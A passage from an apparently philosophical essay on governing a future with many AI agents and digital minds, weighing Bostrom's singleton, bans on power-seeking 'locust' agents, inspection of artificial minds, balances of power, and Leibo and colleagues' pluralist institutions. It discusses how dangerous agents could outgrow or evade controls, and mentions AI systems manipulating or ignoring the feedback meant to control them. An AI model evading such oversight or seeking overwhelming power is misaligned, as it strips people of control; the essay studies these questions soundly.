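| 0.1% | 10.5% | 4.9% | 2,300 years |
| 0.5% | 52.5% | 4.5% | 460 years |
| 0.9% | 94.5% | 4.1% | 255 years |

A tax of half a percent protects the playful agents inside the society, but the society falls behind its rivals, so Bostrom thinks only a singleton, which has no rivals, could maintain such a policy. Even a singleton would have a problem if it met aliens that had never restrained themselves. When a questioner raised this, Carlsmith conceded that the restrained civilisation would lose or get caught in an arms race, though he doubts that there are aliens within reach.

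People who value playful lives could also pay for them without a tax, but Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Powerful workaholics might rob playful agents or get governments to pass laws in the workaholics' favour. Some playful agents might turn into workaholics, with too few workaholics turning playful to replace them. And the survival of the playful kind is a moral public good, so people may leave others to pay for it.

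Bostrom would also consider limiting what workaholics can own and banning the most dangerous agents. He says less about limits on copying, but points out that a government would soon go bankrupt if it guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely.

Distance makes enforcement harder. Bostrom suggests giving every settler a basic desire to obey the singleton's core laws, one of which would require them to build the same desire into all their successors. As technology improved, the singleton would require stricter checks, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

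How fast the chance of defection approached zero would matter. If each generation in a line of settlers has a 1% chance of defecting, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first hundred does. If the chance halves every generation, the chance that any generation ever defects stays below 2%. But if the number of settlements also doubles every generation, halving the risk for each only keeps the expected number of new defections constant. The checks would have to improve faster than the settlements multiplied. Bostrom adds that a singleton could put off settling space widely until it had the technology to stay stable.

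His argument for a singleton applies only if competition would otherwise destroy what we value, which he doesn't claim to know. Even if it would, he treats what we should promote today as a separate question, because a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom describes the corrections for bad government that a singleton would lose. When one state is badly run today, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and foreign inventions may reach those who stay. More successful societies also give reformers an example to follow.

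Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming tyrannical in each century. If outside pressure frees half of all tyrannies each century, about one state in six will be tyrannical in the long run. A singleton that nobody can free has a 35% chance of staying good for ten centuries and less than a 1% chance of staying good for 44. To have an even chance of staying good for 10,000 years, it would have to reduce its risk to about 0.7% per century.

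Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. This would help only as long as the people in charge wanted that variety, whereas rival states can put pressure on a bad government without its consent.

### Banning a few kinds of agent

The first questioner after Carlsmith's talk suggested a more limited restriction, under which people could have any values they liked as long as nobody created locusts. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values were dangerous, but said we would first have to go through all the other ways bad values might have an advantage. He treats sadists as a separate problem, since they aren't necessarily competitive.

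Locusts would be hard to recognise from their behaviour. A locust would begin by building ships and gathering resources, but so would an agent that wants to build a million hospitals in space. By the time the two behaved differently, the locust might be too strong to stop.

Inspectors might one day be able to read an artificial mind's values directly, but even an accurate inspection flags mostly harmless agents when its target is rare enough. Suppose 1 agent in 100,000 is a locust, and an inspection catches 99% of locusts and wrongly flags 1% of other agents. Among a billion agents, it would miss 100 locusts and flag about 10 million harmless agents, so only about one in a thousand flagged agents would be a locust. A second inspection would help only to the extent that its mistakes differed from those of the first.

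A government could instead restrict conduct, such as entering another group's territory or making more than a certain number of copies. Carlsmith lists limits on settling space, reproduction, growth, technological progress and military power among the possible measures, and calls them "scary stuff". Such rules don't require reading minds, but they also restrict harmless agents. And a rule against using a weapon that kills everyone is useless if enforcers can act only after somebody breaks it.

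Another questioner pointed out that there are no locusts today, so the first ones will probably be "half-locusts". Carlsmith replied that the same constraints would then have to apply to agents with any degree of locust-like values. If a law banned agents that give more than 20% of their concern to power for its own sake, and each percentage point of that concern brought a slight advantage, selection would favour agents just below the limit, and most of the population might end up at 19%. A tax that cancelled the advantage at every level would remove this pressure. That is a reason to prefer Bostrom's method even for locusts, if anyone can measure how locust-like an agent is.

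Stopping all change in values would prevent this drift, but it would also prevent moral progress. If people in 1700 had been able to fix their descendants' values, slavery might never have been abolished. Carlsmith compares rulers who destroy anything that might one day overpower them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

It may help to ask why values changed. People can change their minds because of arguments and experience, and still approve of the change when they learn how it happened. It is more worrying when a value spreads only because the agents who hold it win more contracts or make more copies of themselves. Real changes often have both causes, so this test would leave many hard cases.

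### Balancing power

A balance of power can restrain dangerous agents without an authority that can judge everyone's values. Millidge points out that there is a big gap between being more powerful than any other agent and being more powerful than all the others combined. While an agent is in that gap, the others can unite to restrain it. He therefore wants as many AI systems as possible to have values that overlap with ours, even if the systems differ from each other. If someone built a paper clip maximiser, these systems would have a strong reason to stop it together.

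How long other agents have to form an alliance against a growing one depends on how much faster it grows than they do. Suppose one agent starts with 10% of all power and the others hold the rest. If its power grows 10% faster per year than theirs, it takes 23 years to match all of them combined. If its power doubles every month relative to theirs, it takes just over three months. Diplomats might form an alliance in 23 years, but they could easily fail to in three months.

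*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes two difficulties that any joint effort to make AI safe is likely to face. The effort is hard to start, because people disagree about the risks and who should pay, and hesitate if they think others won't join. It also invites free-riding, because those who don't contribute still benefit.

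Suppose nine powers can restrain an outlier if at least six of them take part. Each power that takes part loses 2 units of benefit, and success gives all nine 5 units each, including those that stay out. A power that joins alone loses 2. If exactly five others join, a power gains 3 by joining too. If six others join, it gets 5 by staying out and only 3 by joining. The coalition can therefore work, but it may never form, and every power would rather be one of the three that stay out.

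Better defences would make coalitions less necessary. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, that protect them without giving anyone much more power to attack. He calls this "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *Vitalik's new article*, a translation of his essay "d/acc: one year later"). He has compared it to changing the landscape from open Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered, to one where mountains and rivers make conquest harder and allow better government.

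Buterin's approach also includes shared restrictions. According to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive, the same essay proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and creating a way to impose a global "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware. Somebody would have to control the pause, so even this decentralised plan includes a small amount of central authority. It would be difficult to give that authority enough power to stop a dangerous project without making it the greatest danger.

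A balance of power may not last, either. Bostrom suggests that advanced agents could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. During a war, growing coalitions would compete for members, and some agents with good values might join the winning side on favourable terms. This would guarantee their safety, but the winning coalition would in effect be a singleton. He considers this a destructive and risky way to form one. Millidge also thinks a singleton may eventually form, because it cannot be undone once it exists.

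Even a lasting balance wouldn't solve the problem Bostrom started with. Defences stop invaders, but workaholics can outgrow everyone else without invading anybody.

### Many communities under thin rules

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single way of life is best for everyone, so utopia should be a framework in which people can try many. People could found religious orders, communes or capitalist towns, with rules as strict as they liked, provided members joined voluntarily and could leave. Nobody could impose their utopia on others. A central authority would stop communities from invading each other and protect the right to leave.

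Letting communities live differently, as long as their members can leave, gives each way of life some protection and lets people learn from the results, much as Mill hoped. But the right to leave is weaker than it sounds. Children don't choose the community they are born into, and Nozick admitted that they raise difficult problems. Digital minds raise harder ones, because a community could design members who never want to leave.

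Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose a similar variety for AI, though with less reliance on a central authority. They reject the assumption that rational people would agree about ethics if they had enough time and information. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together despite permanent disagreement. Someone who loses a lawsuit may obey the judge without sharing the judge's values, because the process seems fair, because the police would enforce the ruling, or because the legal system benefits them in other ways.

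Leibo and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems:

- Systems should know the context they are working in, such as the region, the occasion and people's social roles.
- Communities should be able to adapt the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over how systems behave, with overlapping responsibilities.

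A comedy-writing assistant could then risk an offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. Leibo and colleagues argue that a single system that had to suit every setting would be bland in all of them.

They may be wrong that disagreement is permanent, since the disagreements we observe are between people with limited time, information and patience. But their proposal doesn't depend on its being permanent. If people eventually agree, we will have lost fairly little by building institutions to manage disagreement, whereas a plan that relies on agreement fails if people never agree.

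Even thin rules aren't neutral, because supposedly universal principles, Leibo and colleagues argue, contain assumptions from the culture of whoever wrote them. Nozick's right to leave, for example, assumes that individuals matter more than the families or religious orders they belong to. People are also bad at telling their own essential rules from arbitrary ones, because breaking either kind can bring the same punishment. This is a reason not to abolish other people's customs casually, but it also means that cutting the common rules to a minimum may remove an essential one.

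Communities also affect outsiders. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, environmental groups that campaign for laws binding everyone, and social media companies whose rules apply to billions of people. A common authority has to settle such disputes, so groups have a reason to try to control it.

Copying could make it easy for one community to outvote the others. Suppose two communities start with equal populations, and one doubles every year while the other stays the same size. After ten years the first has 1,024 times as many members, and will win every vote if each member has one. If each community has one vote instead, the first can split into a thousand communities and still win. So the common rules would need to cover reproduction or fix each founding community's share of votes, which would make them less thin.

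Leibo and colleagues say the fundamental danger is that any person, AI system or close coalition might gain overwhelming power. They would rather strengthen institutions than rely on removing the desire for power from every agent. But they ask what happens if AI systems become able to manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to control them. Fines, bad reputations and exclusion work only on agents that others can still hurt or refuse to deal with. Thin rules therefore depend on a balance of power or on an authority that nobody can ignore.

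### How bodies suppress cancer

An animal's body keeps hundreds of specialised types of cell working together while preventing almost all its cells from multiplying at the body's expense. In the human body, which has about 30 trillion cells, cells normally divide only when they receive the right signals. Damaged cells often self-destruct, and immune cells destroy some of those that don't.

Having several defences makes a great difference. Suppose each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of losing any particular defence during a lifetime, and cells lose them independently:

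| Defences a cell must lose to become cancerous | Expected number of cancerous cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.00003 |

This is too optimistic, because a cell that has lost some of its defences may multiply. Suppose each of the 30 cells that have lost two defences grows into a million cells before anything stops it. We would then expect 30 of their descendants to lose the third defence as well. Good defences therefore have to act before a partly uncontrolled line of cells has grown.

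Elephants provide some evidence that evolution can strengthen these defences. An elephant has many times more cells than a human, and so more that could become cancerous, but in 2015 Abegglen and colleagues estimated that about 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11–25% of humans. They also reported that African elephants have at least 20 copies of the gene TP53, while humans have one. TP53 helps damaged cells stop dividing or self-destruct.

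But the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that about one in five people develops cancer. Some cancers outlive the body in which they began. Tasmanian devils spread a facial cancer to each other by biting, and a tumour that spreads between dogs during mating has persisted for thousands of years.

Millidge's comparison of rebellious minds to cancer suggests that a society should use several independent safeguards and intervene early. But it provides little evidence that strict control can preserve varied values. Almost all the cells in a body have nearly the same genes and can pass them on only if the body reproduces, so they already share an interest. Bodies therefore show only that strict control can preserve varied methods of pursuing what is, in effect, a single goal.

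Bodies can also kill suspicious cells without wronging them. A body benefits if it destroys a thousand healthy cells to stop one tumour, but it would be monstrous for a government to kill a thousand innocent people to stop one criminal. Too much suppression still harms bodies, as when the immune system attacks healthy tissue.

Finally, evolution improved these defences over hundreds of millions of years, as countless animals with worse ones died. A singleton would have no rivals, so selection could not improve its defences this way. The singleton would have to get them roughly right at the first attempt or correct them itself.

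### Does the case for control prove too much?

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković objects to the idea that diversity is a danger to suppress. He argues that if settling space is undesirable because it leads to diversity and so to war, as Torres claims, then technological change and growing freedom on Earth are undesirable too, because they also lead to diversity.

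Ćirković cites history in support of his position, describing religious wars, the Holocaust, Stalin's and Mao's purges and the Cambodian killing fields as attempts to impose uniformity. He also objects to talk of "granting" people the freedom to change their bodies, because he thinks a right isn't something a government may give or withhold. He considers the suppression of personal freedom comparable to death or worse. In a note, he adds that much of this may apply to Bostrom's singleton, and that all realistic singletons may be repugnant.

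The practical side of this objection is hard to answer. An authority with the power to stop any group from becoming dangerous can also suppress harmless differences. Its officials will be tempted to call their opponents dangerous, and nobody will be strong enough to overrule them. Carlsmith similarly warns that people who favour more control from above tend to imagine it working perfectly, but may get a totalitarian or incompetent version.

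But Ćirković's argument works best against the claim that diversity inevitably leads to war. Someone can reject that claim and still think that a few variants are too dangerous to allow. A government can ban homemade nuclear weapons without opposing religious diversity, even if the ban restricts how one sect worships.

His historical examples also support more than one conclusion. The Nazis tried to destroy diversity, but before they took power they were one of many political movements in a fairly free country. Keeping them out of power would have restricted one movement and protected far more variety than it removed. The same history is evidence against both unlimited tolerance and unlimited power, because it shows that murderous groups can take control of a state.

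### Would a controlled world stagnate?

A world could also lose its diversity without tyranny. The economist Robin Hanson has warned of what he calls cultural drift. In his view, the world's cultures used to vary a good deal, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Modern communication and trade have made cultures more alike, so selection has fewer alternatives to act on, and harmful changes can accumulate everywhere at once. He points to falling birth rates as an example.

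Suppose a culture has a 30% chance of improving in a given century and otherwise gets worse. A single world culture would have a 70% chance of getting worse, while the chance that ten independent cultures all get worse is about 3%. If any improve, the others can copy them. This argument assumes that the cultures are independent and that people can recognise an improvement.

Carlsmith takes this fear seriously. He compares a tightly controlled world to a guild or monopoly that keeps newcomers out, and lists an end to discovery and experiment among its possible harms. Bostrom replies that a singleton needn't ban novelty, because it could intervene later if a development turned out badly. That would work for developments slow enough to reverse, but people who expect the singleton to intervene may never try anything bold.

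If Hanson's cure for stagnation is competition between cultures, it brings back the danger that led Bostrom to propose a singleton. A compromise would let societies compete for members who are free to leave, but limit war and copying. The societies that spread would then at least be ones people chose, although people can choose badly.

### Which mistakes are reversible?

Supporters and critics of control both worry about permanent mistakes. Nobody can recall a self-copying agent once it has spread to a thousand stars. But Bostrom expects that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control could prevent any internal challenge forever, so its founders' moral errors might never be corrected.

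Lock-in is particularly dangerous because we can be confident in our values and still be wrong. People in the past were confident of many moral views that now seem appalling, and ours may look as bad to people who know more. A ruler who made today's best values permanent would also preserve today's mistakes. But restricting nothing can also lead to lock-in, if those who grow fastest end up owning everything.

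At the end of Carlsmith's talk, a questioner said that his conclusion sounded much like the limited constraints that liberal democracies already put on capitalism. Carlsmith largely agreed, saying that "sometimes the true take is kind of boring". He thinks the best futures require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like agents, combined with freedom from below.

If so, the details of the restraint matter more than the choice between freedom and control. Rules could expire unless people renewed them. One body could inspect agents, another judge them and a third use force. The authority could have power over weapons and large-scale copying but none over speech or voting. Such limits would make the authority less likely to become oppressive, but they would also slow its response. They suit dangers that develop over years much better than an agent that doubles its power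 every month. For a danger that fast, people would have to agree in advance on who may act and when their authority ends.
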